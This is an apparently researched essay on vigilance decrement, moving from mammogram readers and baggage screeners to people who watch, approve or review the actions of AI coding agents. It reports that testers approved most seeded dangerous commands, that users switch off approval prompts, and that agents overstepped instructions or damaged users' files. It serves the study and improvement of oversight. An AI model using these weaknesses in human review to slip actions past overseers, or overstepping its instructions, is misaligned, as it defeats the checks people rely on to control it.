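Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in Medline and found only four from real working conditions. Two were about radar operators. A 1944 Royal Air Force report described a fall in detection after 30 minutes among operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes among those looking for aircraft, but gave few details of its methods. A later study mixed simulated targets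 into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators. The other two studies were about airport baggage and mammograms.

### A million mammograms

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues took their data from a trial of a remedy for the decrement. In the English breast screening programme, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If both go through a list in the same order and both tire, they will be least reliable on the same women's mammograms. The trial ran at 46 centres for a year from 2012. In one arm, the second reader went through each list in reverse order. This did not increase the number of cancers found. But the lists were short, with a median of 35 women, so the trial could not reveal a decline that takes longer to develop.

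Readers often went through several lists without stopping. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the software's record of the time of each decision to reconstruct unbroken stretches of work. They counted 20 minutes without a decision as a break and numbered each woman by her place in the sequence since the reader's last break. Cut-offs of 10 minutes and of one, three and eight hours gave the same pattern. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and 360 readers, who each had to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, and doctors diagnosed another 2,046 from symptoms within three years.

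As readers worked through the mammograms of 200 consecutive women, the number of cancers they found did not measurably change, but they recalled fewer women and worked faster. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th woman, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the full drop in the recall rate would mean 28,400 fewer recalls a year, all of which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues count as unnecessary. At the median reading time of 36 seconds, 200 women would take about two hours.

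The finding on cancers is less precise than the size of the study suggests. In the model, each additional five women since the last break multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. The conclusion that detection did not change rests on this interval including 1. Over 100 women, or 20 steps of five, 0.998 compounds to about 0.96, so the best estimate is that readers found about 4% fewer cancers by the 100th woman, with an interval from 11% fewer to 2% more. By the 200th woman, the estimate is 8% fewer, with an interval from 21% fewer to 3% more. In the mildest of the three classic laboratory curves, detection fell from 85% to 75%, a relative loss of 12%. The mammogram data make a loss of that size within the first 100 women unlikely, but do not rule out a smaller one.

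A stricter criterion would also produce a smaller loss. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that readers' criterion for recall became stricter with time on task while d′ did not change. Suppose a reader starts by catching 81% of cancers, the share that the whole screening process caught, and wrongly recalls 3.9% of healthy women. If d′ stays the same and false recalls drop to 2.5%, roughly as they did over 200 women, the reader ends by catching 75%, or about 7% fewer cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the loss could be much smaller, because readers recall women on such slight signs that the ones they stop recalling hardly ever have cancer. The data fit both a 7% loss and a much smaller one.

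### Ruling out the order of the women

Readers might also recall fewer women late in a session because the women differ. If clinics happened to put women with suspicious mammograms near the top of the list, recalls would fall through the session even if the readers' performance stayed the same.

Two readers went through each list in opposite orders, so the first woman in a list of 40 for one reader was the last for the other. The recall rate fell and reading times shortened in both directions, across roughly half a million women read each way. If the order of the women had caused the fall in recall, the rate would have risen for readers who started at the bottom, so this is strong evidence that the change comes from the readers. The comparison stops at the 60th woman and does not cover the later part of the 200.

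The decline could also appear if quick readers with low recall rates chose long sessions. They would make up most of the data at the 150th woman, so the average would fall even if no individual reader changed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sessions that reached a given minimum length, so that the same sessions supplied the early and late figures. Recall rates and reading times still fell, and they also fell when the analysis included cases that readers had taken out of order.

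Breaks partly reversed the fall in recall rate. Readers recalled about 5% of women when they started work after at least eight hours away, or 4.7% if starts after shorter breaks are included. In both cases the rate then fell at a similar pace. Because readers make the most false recalls just after a break, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that screening programmes let them read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row if they wish, choose their own breaks, and work with few interruptions.

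Whether to recommend breaks depends on how a programme weighs misses against false alarms. A reader who recalls more women after a break probably also catches a few more cancers, and the confidence interval for cancer detection is wide enough to include such an increase. The mammogram data fit Broadbent's suspicion that rest makes observers more willing to report. Where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, this effect is an advantage.

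### The Norwegian readers

The earlier mammogram study, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, covered 610,104 women and 148 readers in Norway's screening programme. Fifteen minutes without a decision counted as a break. Between the first ten women and the hundredth, cancers found fell by 0.2 per thousand women (5%) and false recalls fell by 10 per thousand (19%). Both changes were statistically significant.

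The two studies have similar estimates, but only one reports fewer cancers detected because the estimates differ in statistical significance. The English estimate for the first hundred women is a loss of about 4%, close to the Norwegian 5%. The English recall rate fell by 9.7 per thousand over the same stretch, compared with a fall of 10 false recalls per thousand in Norway.

The Norwegian researchers had no data on cancers that readers missed, so they could not calculate the hit rate. They also could not rule out that readers put difficult cases aside for later, or that women at higher risk came earlier in the batches. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest why the loss might really be larger in Norway. English readers find about twice as many cancers per thousand women and spend longer on each case, so a stricter criterion or faster reading may lead to a smaller loss for them. Women's risk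 and the screening interval also differ between the two countries, they add.

Taken at face value, the Norwegian figures mean that readers avoided 50 false recalls for every cancer they missed. A stricter criterion for recall produces this pattern, which differs from the laboratory decline mainly in size. The Norwegian researchers estimated that faster reading accounted for 17% of the drop in cancers found, so most of the drop had some other cause.

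### Experiments with many abnormal images

Radiology researchers usually cannot wait for rare diseases to turn up, so they build test sets with a large share of abnormal images. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six such studies, combining two of them. Between 41% and 76% of the cases were abnormal. In radiology, sensitivity is the hit rate and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. The table gives the estimated change in each, in percentage points, from the start to the end of a sitting. Asterisks mark changes with p < 0.05.

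| Images | Cases in a sitting | Change in hit rate | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 27 | +15* | +8* |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 | +7 |
| X-rays of bones | 60 | −1 | +27* |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | +5 |
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41* | +3 |

Readers became 9% to 23% faster in every study that recorded time. Specificity rose throughout, which again suggests a stricter criterion, but the change in hit rate varied. It rose in the shortest sitting and fell sharply in the CT study, where readers scored 10% of scans with a nodule as clear in the first 25 cases and 41% in the last 25.

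The CT study was unusual because the scans scrolled past at a fixed speed. It is the most like watching radar of the five tasks, since a nodule could appear and disappear while the reader wasn't paying attention. The drop is still hard to interpret. The study used only a few case orders, so difficult scans may have clustered near the end, and none of the six studies was designed to measure time on task.

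Radiologists in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they miss a tumour. Several studies have found that radiologists' results in experiments predict their clinical results poorly, a discrepancy researchers call the laboratory effect. When half the images in a test set are abnormal, readers also learn to expect abnormality, which changes how they search.

### The prevalence effect

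People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this prevalence effect in 2005 with simulated baggage. When they lowered the share of bags that held a threat from 50% to 1%, both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate fell. Radiologists show a similar effect when they look for blood clots in the lungs, but Gur and colleagues found no effect in an experiment with chest X-rays when prevalence varied between 2% and 28%.

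Wolfe and Van Wert explained the effect in 2010 with a multiple-decision model of visual search. A searcher examines one object in the image at a time and reports it as a target if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the searcher moves on to another object, until they reach a second threshold, the quitting threshold, and declare the image clear. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting an object and quit sooner. They can therefore miss a threat because they looked at it and dismissed it, or because they never got to it.

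The prevalence effect is easy to confuse with the effect of time on task because, as Craig argued in 1978, observers learn how rare targets are during a session. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) separates the two effects. In the experiment, 71 professional screeners inspected X-ray images of cabin baggage in two one-hour sessions, three to five weeks apart. Half of the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. The screeners knew the share of bags with weapons in advance.

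During the first 20 minutes, the false-alarm rate rose when threats were common and fell when they were rare. After that, the screeners' criterion for reporting a threat did not change. Fatigue should shift the criterion in the same direction in both sessions, so the opposite shifts must come from learning how common threats were. The screeners had to learn this from experience, because telling them the rate was not enough. Since the learning took about 20 minutes, it could account for much of the early drop in the classic vigilance curve. In one of Wolfe's studies, short bursts with many targets reversed the effect of rare targets.

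The same experiment bears on how researchers measure detection. By the usual d′, screeners were better at telling threats from harmless objects when threats were rare, which is hard to believe. Buser and colleagues concluded that bags with threats vary more in how suspicious they look than harmless bags do, so the two evidence curves do not have the same spread. If b is the spread of the harmless curve divided by the spread of the threat curve, then

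hit rate = Φ(a − b × k)

where k is the cut-off, as before, and a sets the hit rate when k is zero. The screeners' data gave b = 0.65, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.89, while the usual formula assumes 1. With b at 0.65, a stricter criterion costs fewer hits. If it holds for mammograms too, the reader in the earlier example would lose about 5% of cancers rather than 7%.

### Simulated threats in real baggage

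Screeners so rarely see real bombs and guns that airports cannot use them to measure detection. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, the aviation version of seeded items. The software adds a stored image of a threat to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fictional. If the screener misses a fictional threat, the software shows where it was. The added images make targets more common, which should reduce the prevalence effect, and they let airports calculate each screener's hit rate.

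Buser tested how far that hit rate can be trusted, using four years of data from one airport with 1.2 million projected threats. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough to rank screeners roughly. By the end of the period, the airport needed about 205 for the same reliability, probably because screeners had become better at the test and so differed less from each other. She also compared the scores with 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on projected threats were more likely to find the real items. On average they found 79.5%, below their hit rate on the projections. In another study, a third of projected images were judged to look unrealistic, so screeners may sometimes be noticing that an image is fake rather than recognizing the weapon.

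The projection software records whether a screener rejected a bag, but not whether a rejected bag without a projection held a bottle of water or a knife. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, so a lower hit rate could reflect either lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion for rejecting bags.

### Longer sessions at the X-ray screen

Airports have a practical reason to question the 20-minute limit. Many are moving screeners from the checkpoint to quiet remote rooms, and with short sessions staff spend a good deal of time walking there and back.

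The experiment with 71 screeners also tested breaks. About half rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of screening, as the European rule requires, while the others worked for the full hour. Detection did not decline in either group, and breaks made no difference to hits or false alarms. Measured with the unequal curves, sensitivity was slightly higher in the second 20 minutes than in the first. The screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, and an hour in a laboratory cannot show the effects of that distress over months of shifts. Targets were also far more common in the experiment than at a real checkpoint.

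In 2007, Ghylin and colleagues tested professional screeners over a much longer stretch of four one-hour blocks. Hits, false alarms and response times all fell between the first hour and the later ones. The sensitivity measure A′ did not decline, so the screeners had probably become quicker and less willing to report a threat. The results were broken down only by the hour, so the researchers could not tell when in the first hour the change began.

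Meuter and Lacherez (2016) studied real screening work at an international airport, using projected threats and sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate held steady when screeners inspected fewer than 5.4 images a minute, but at faster rates it fell with time on task. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports this fall as from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, while Buser's thesis reports a fall of two percentage points. If the larger figure is right, the chance of a miss more than doubled, from 6% to 13%, and most of the rise came after the 20-minute limit.

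Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month field study, with the permission of the national aviation authorities. They randomly assigned screeners at one airport to two groups. The 22 in the study group could work for up to an hour in a remote room and stop earlier if they felt tired, while the 19 in the control group worked for about 20 minutes at a time. The study group's sessions averaged 35 minutes. The study group detected 85.5% of projected threats and the control group 85.7%. The study group also reported no more distress than the control group, and somewhat more engagement.

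Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell only when screeners were inspecting many images a minute, as they were for about 15% of the images. Screeners also worked faster and rejected fewer bags as time went on, regardless of how many images they inspected per minute. They said afterwards that they found it difficult to continue after about 39 minutes on average, and that the best session length was about 32 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest limiting sessions to 30 to 40 minutes once the result has been repeated at other airports.

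In the largest airport data set, the hit rate did fall with time on task, and more steeply under a high load. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 images with projected threats, which 1,482 screeners had inspected over two years in sessions of about 20 minutes. Each additional standard deviation of time on task multiplied the odds of detection by 0.974. If images arrive evenly through a 20-minute session, this implies a fall of about one percentage point, from roughly 87.4% to 86.4%, compared with 10 to 20 points in laboratory studies. Screeners in the quiet remote room had a hit rate 1.1 points higher than those at the checkpoint, but it fell just as fast.

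This result is consistent with the field study, which was too small to detect a decline of one percentage point. Its 22 screeners saw about 6,300 projected threats. The difference in hit rate between two halves of those images would be uncertain by nearly two percentage points either way, even if every image were independent.

It is less clear why the decline is steeper under a high load. Buser and colleagues favour Rubinstein's dynamic-allocation resource theory, in which people speed up and report less to save effort. But they measured load as images inspected per minute, which depends partly on how fast the screener chooses to work. Skimming would therefore produce both a high measured load and a low hit rate. To find out whether pressure causes the steeper decline, an airport would have to vary the flow of bags.

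Airports are replacing flat X-ray images with CT images that screeners can turn and enlarge. Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, in *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search*, tested simulated versions of both on 695 members of the public, who searched online for 20 or 30 minutes. One bag in five held a target. People found more targets and raised fewer false alarms with the interactive images, though they usually took longer. With both kinds of image, they became faster and more likely to answer "absent" as the session went on, so they missed more targets but raised fewer false alarms. Detection changed gradually, including after the 20-minute mark, and did not collapse at any particular minute. The participants were untrained, and the researchers excluded about a sixth of those who remained after earlier checks because they did worse than chance.

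Speed and colleagues designed the study that would best answer how time on task affects professional screeners. They planned to have about 240 officers from six American airports inspect X-ray images for two hours without a break, and to measure detection, false alarms and eye movements in five-minute intervals. About one bag in ten would contain a threat. They also imaged the same bags with the threat removed, so that comparing the two images would isolate the effect of the threat. They published the design before they had results.

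### Why professionals hold up

The simplest explanation is that screeners and readers control the pace and the target stays in view. A tumour is still on the screen when a reader's attention returns, whereas a radar blip may have vanished. In the studies that See and colleagues pooled in 1995, no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds. Speed and colleagues note that officers can stop or reverse the conveyor belt. In field inspection, detection declined over several hours among people who looked for weeds from an aircraft, but people who checked aircraft parts for flaws at their own pace performed equally well throughout four hours. The 41-point loss with CT scans that scrolled at a fixed speed also fits this explanation.

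But the volunteers in the online study missed more targets as time went on, even though they could look at each bag for as long as they liked. Control over pace protects against brief lapses, but it does not stop people from deciding sooner that there is nothing to find, and nearly every study of screeners and readers found that they sped up. Speeding up may reduce experts' accuracy only slightly, because they seem to take in the overall character of an image at a glance, sometimes within a quarter of a second, and can direct their search to the right places.

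Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also suggest that readers are motivated by wanting to reduce illness, not just to obey an experimenter. This explanation is weaker, because the wartime radar operators' detection fell even though they had strong reasons to find submarines, and the 71 screeners in the laboratory showed no such fall even though they had no passengers to protect.

People may improve as they warm up to the task while they are beginning to tire, which could hide a decline for a while. Readers improved on both measures over 27 mammograms, and the screeners' sensitivity rose after their first 20 minutes. Real jobs also include unscheduled rests. Craig noted in 1985 that factory inspectors often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a stretch, and airport officers stop to consult a colleague or wait for passengers to clear the belt.

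In the field study, differences between individual screeners accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, load, date and time of day combined. Airports would probably reduce misses more by selecting and training screeners than by adjusting session length.

The main weakness in the evidence is that people in the largest studies could stop when they wanted. A reader who notices her concentration going after 60 women can take a break, so her data end before her performance declines. Setting a minimum session length removes differences between fast and slow readers, but it also keeps only the sessions when the reader felt able to continue. The same problem applies to the airport screeners who could work for an hour but stopped after 35 minutes on average. These studies support letting trained people choose when to rest, but not requiring everyone to review for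 two hours without a break.

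## People who review the output and actions of AI systems

Some people who review AI systems control the pace of their work, as mammogram readers do, while others have less control, more like people taking Mackworth's clock test. Organisations rely heavily on both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI agents, systems that take actions such as running commands or editing files. Of these agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

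### Four review jobs

A person who watches a live agent or a dashboard sees actions scroll past or indicators change, and has to step in when something goes wrong. A person who approves actions one by one gets a prompt before the agent does anything risky, such as deleting a file, and the agent waits for an answer. Other reviewers read transcripts, the full records of what an AI system wrote or did, that an automatic filter has flagged as suspicious. Log samplers read randomly chosen records to find problems that the filter missed. The ratings in the table are judgements based on how each job usually works.

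| Job | Who sets the pace | Does the evidence stay on screen? | How rare are real problems? | What must the reviewer remember? | How engaging is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a live agent or dashboard | The agent | Only briefly | Very rare | The agent's goal and its recent steps | Low, with long quiet stretches |
| Approving actions one by one | The agent decides when to ask, the reviewer how long to look | Yes, but often only one line of it | Very rare | The original request and what earlier commands did | Low, and it interrupts other work |
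| Reading flagged transcripts | The reviewer, within any quota | Yes | Fairly common if the filter is good | The policy and earlier parts of a long record | Moderate to high, since cases differ |
| Sampling logs | The reviewer, within any quota | Yes | As rare as in all traffic | The policy and what normal records look like | Low to moderate |

Watching an AI agent work live is the review job most like the clock test. The agent sets the pace, and a bad action may take effect before the watcher notices it. A recording helps the watcher find out later what happened but doesn't help them stop it.

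Reviewing sampled logs is the task most like reading mammograms, but a reviewer can't take in a transcript at a glance. In a long transcript, the reviewer may have to remember an instruction from page 3 to recognize a problem on page 30.

Reading flagged transcripts has the same advantages as sampling logs, and problems are also much more common among the transcripts the reviewer reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for one such filter, an automatic check that blocks risky actions by the company's coding agent. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and caught 83% of 52 real ones in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, a filter with these error rates would flag about 8 of them along with 40 harmless actions. About one flagged action in six would then be dangerous, compared with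 one in 1,000 before filtering. This should weaken the prevalence effect, although nobody will see the two dangerous actions that the filter missed unless someone samples the logs.

Approving an AI system's actions falls between the clock test and mammography. The prompt stays up until the reviewer answers, so the evidence is still there after a lapse in attention. But the right answer is nearly always "yes", so approving can become a habit, as pressing the key does in the SART.

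### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the most direct test of how detection changes during AI review. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length.

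The testers' chance of a miss therefore rose from about 83% to 95%. Their hit rate fell by 12 points, which is within the 10 to 20 points lost in the classic experiments, but observers in those experiments still caught at least half of the signals at the end. The testers started with a hit rate of only about 17% and lost about 70% of it.

The difference is probably not due to chance. Anthropic did not publish how many testers had answered at least 50 prompts. The overall rate of 13.6% implies at most about 300, if testers in between had rates between 5% and 17%. Even if there were only 100, their true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%, still below 17%.

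A bigger problem is that the groups may have contained different kinds of people. Anthropic does not state that it placed the dangerous command at random. If the placement was not random, testers who had answered 50 prompts by that point may have been people who approved everything quickly from the start. The experiment also has no data on minutes worked, breaks or false alarms. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not harm anything of their own. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check does better than people.

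Most testers approved these clearly dangerous commands even early on, and misses on such obvious signals suggest lapses in attention. Many were probably not reading the prompts, although some may have read the command and assumed it was harmless in a test environment.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported in an earlier article. These figures do not show how carefully users read the prompts. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. If a reviewer caught 17% of the dangerous commands at the start of a session and 5% by the end, their approval rate would rise by only about 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice in a log.

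Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. They may, but they also reject plans because they want a different design, which has little to do with danger.

Plans also give a reviewer more information. Most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, often looked at only part of a request, with 31.8% checking the file it named and 25.2% focusing on the command or title. Some clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely.

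Careful reading may not be enough to catch harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents caused with people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Even an alert reviewer cannot tell whether the script is harmful if she sees only the command, so breaks will not help with this problem, though showing her the script might.

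In 80 of the 290 reports, the users had switched off the prompts. This lowers coverage, the share of items that a person reviews, rather than the hit rate. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had created rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Coverage also falls with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from another Anthropic study, that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the share at over 40% after about 750 sessions. An organisation that measures how well its reviewers detect problems will therefore overstate the protection they provide if many actions never reach them.

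### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Reviewers also approve agents' work more often as months pass. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. These people did 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025. When the researchers split each person's reviews in half by date, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

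The median time from a change's submission to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This is mostly waiting time, so it does not measure how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers check less after seeing many acceptable changes. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But the agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, it would get more approvals and fewer comments even from reviewers who judged every change correctly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality.

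They also tried to separate each reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approval better. This is only weak evidence that better agents don't explain the trend, because experience and the date increase together.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) reanalysed the same reviews in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* and found no decline in four measures of comment quality, including the range of vocabulary and how often comments referred to specific code. Comments averaged about 17 words throughout. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the quality of those comments did not noticeably decline. They may have skipped some changes and read the others as closely as before, or they may have had less to criticise.

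Neither analysis shows what happens within a sitting. The data include the time of each review, so researchers could use the gaps between reviews to reconstruct unbroken stretches of work, as the English mammogram study did. They would still need to know which changes were faulty to calculate a hit rate.

### When detection improves during a session

An experiment with coding agents found the opposite of a vigilance decrement. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent fault that the checks missed in two. People did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions had scored, then did another three.

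Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent faults in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%), although smartwatch measurements suggested that their physical arousal declined gradually over the session.

The feedback between rounds probably explains much of the improvement. One participant reported checking more thoroughly after learning that they had failed a task they thought had gone well. Practice may have helped too. Fatigue may still have hurt performance, but by less than these gains. In most approval work, nobody tells reviewers about the faults they missed.

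In 65 of the 71 silent-fault tasks, people did more than run the required checks, such as trying an example of their own. But only 35 of these extra checks produced evidence that could have revealed the fault. When people missed the fault and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

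Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task right after a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the researchers call the result suggestive. If the result is right, the extra care people take after a visible fault can disappear after one correct task.

### Watching automation that nearly always works

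None of these studies involved people who watch a live agent without approving its actions. The nearest evidence comes from people who monitor other kinds of automation. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails.

In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman studied how well people monitoring an automated system detect a single failure. Anthropic's experiment was similar in that each tester saw only one dangerous command. This design measures the share of people who catch the failure, so it needs many participants. But it tests the situation that matters most in real oversight, when a person has seen the system work many times and never seen it fail. An experiment with 30 failures in an hour would teach people to expect them.

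Performance also declines with time in watching jobs other than driving an automated car. In *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall report that security camera operators detect fewer threats over time even when they are highly motivated, and that lifeguards' performance can fall within five minutes in complex conditions. They do not give the size of either decline. People who watch AI agents have a similar job, in which they have little to do and do not control the pace, so an organisation should assume that their detection declines at least as much as it does in laboratory experiments until someone tests it.

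### Telling decline from habitual trust

A reviewer who approves a bad action in the fourth hour may be tired, or she may have trusted the agent from the start. Anthropic's figures suggest that most of the problem was there from early on. Testers missed about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands early in the session and about 95 of every 100 after 50 prompts, so the passage of the session accounts for at most about 12 of the 95 later misses.

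Even those 12 points may not be due to fatigue. Fifty harmless commands in a row are evidence that the agent is safe, so a tester could reasonably come to trust it more without being any less alert. If fatigue caused the drop, testers should be back at about 17% on the first prompt of the next morning, but if they had learned to trust the agent, they should still be near 5%.

A break can separate the two causes because it gives the reviewer rest but no new information about the agent. If the hit rate on seeded items recovers after a break, fatigue or boredom was probably responsible. If it stays low, the likely cause is trust or a belief that problems are rare. A visible failure separates the causes less well because it gives the reviewer a reason for distrust and also comes as a surprise, which can restore attention by itself, as the telephone message did for Mackworth's observers.

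Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest signs an organisation could look for in its records. One is that reviewers spend less time on each item while their approval rate stays the same. Another is that review time does not increase when the agent's actions become more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

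These signs are useful but ambiguous. Reviewers may work faster because they have learned the task, and disagree less because the agent has improved. The English mammogram readers also sped up, with no measurable loss in cancers found. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend seeded items, which they call canaries, and suggest that a missed canary could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance rather than improve oversight.

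Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because attention declines during a session and skills are lost over months of relying on AI. Most of their evidence concerns overreliance and lost skills, which breaks don't remedy. They also recommend regular practice at the task without AI, which makes more sense than breaks for a reviewer who can no longer do the work herself.

### Rules on session length

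Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but, unlike the EU rules for airport screeners, sets no limit on session length. A company could give its reviewers the abilities the Act requires and still have them work for four hours without a rest. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and intervene or override it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

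Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that share high-stakes work among several people, but they give no durations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, comes closer to a working rule. It advises organisations to set a maximum review load for each reviewer, risk level and time period, and to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers if the load exceeds it. It leaves the maximum to each organisation, which would have to derive it from its own data on approvals per hour, time spent on each item and detection of seeded errors.

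They also describe a way to measure how many problems reviewers miss because of their working conditions. An organisation has people judge past cases with plenty of time, then compares their answers with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The difference would not show how many of the misses come from long sessions unless the organisation also recorded how long each reviewer had been working.

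Limiting how many requests a reviewer handles may matter as much as limiting how long they work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to its reviewer with one that refers 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because routine requests use up the reviewer's attention. The argument is based on modelling, not tests of people.

Anthropic's approach is to ask people for approval less often. Auto mode lets most actions through without a prompt and returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but it doesn't recommend a limit on how long they should review without a break.

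## How human reliability methods allow for time on task

To decide how long its reviewers should work without a break, a company has to estimate how much more they miss as a shift goes on. Engineers in the nuclear industry make this kind of estimate with human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how often people fail at a defined task. The analyst starts with a base human error probability, the chance that a person fails at that type of task on one occasion under ordinary conditions. The analyst then multiplies it by factors for time pressure, poor instructions, fatigue and other working conditions. If an operator misreads a gauge once in 1,000 readings and poor lighting doubles the chance of an error, the adjusted probability is 2 in 1,000. Analysts use the result to help calculate how often an accident would happen.

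Four established methods allow for long or monotonous work in different ways. We can compare them using the example of a reviewer who misses 15% of problems when fresh, the starting miss rate in the mildest of the classic laboratory curves.

### Monotony in THERP and HEART

Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories developed THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, in the 1960s, mainly for nuclear weapons assembly. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, extended it to nuclear plants, and the final version of the handbook came out in 1983. The handbook treats monotony as a matter of stress. People make the fewest errors when they are moderately busy, and more when a job demands too much or too little. When the task load is very low, the analyst doubles the error probability for both novices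 and skilled workers.

The doubling depends on how quiet the job is, not on how long the person has been doing it. An analyst who judged the review work too quiet to keep anyone alert would put the reviewer's miss rate at 30% in the first minute, after two hours and after eight hours.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, does include time. Williams (1988), in *A data-based method for assessing and reducing human error to improve operational performance*, designed it to help engineers assess how likely human errors are and redesign systems to reduce them. The analyst picks one of nine generic types of task, each with its own base probability, and then decides which of 38 error-producing conditions apply. Each condition has a factor, the most by which it can multiply the chance of an error. The analyst also judges what proportion of that worst case is present, from 0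 to 1. For each condition, the base probability is multiplied by

(factor − 1) × assessed proportion + 1

Boredom, for example, has a factor of about 1.4. If the analyst thinks the job is half as boring as it could be, the multiplier is (1.4 − 1) × 0.5 + 1, or 1.2.

A separate condition covers prolonged inactivity and highly repetitive tasks with a low mental workload. Analysts usually quote its factor as 1.1 for the first half hour and 1.05 for each later hour. This wording does not specify whether the hourly increases compound. If they do, the factor is 1.18 after two hours (1.1 × 1.05^1.5) and 1.59 after eight. If they add up instead, the factors are 1.18 and 1.48. With the condition fully present, the reviewer misses about 18% after two hours either way, and 22% to 24% after eight.

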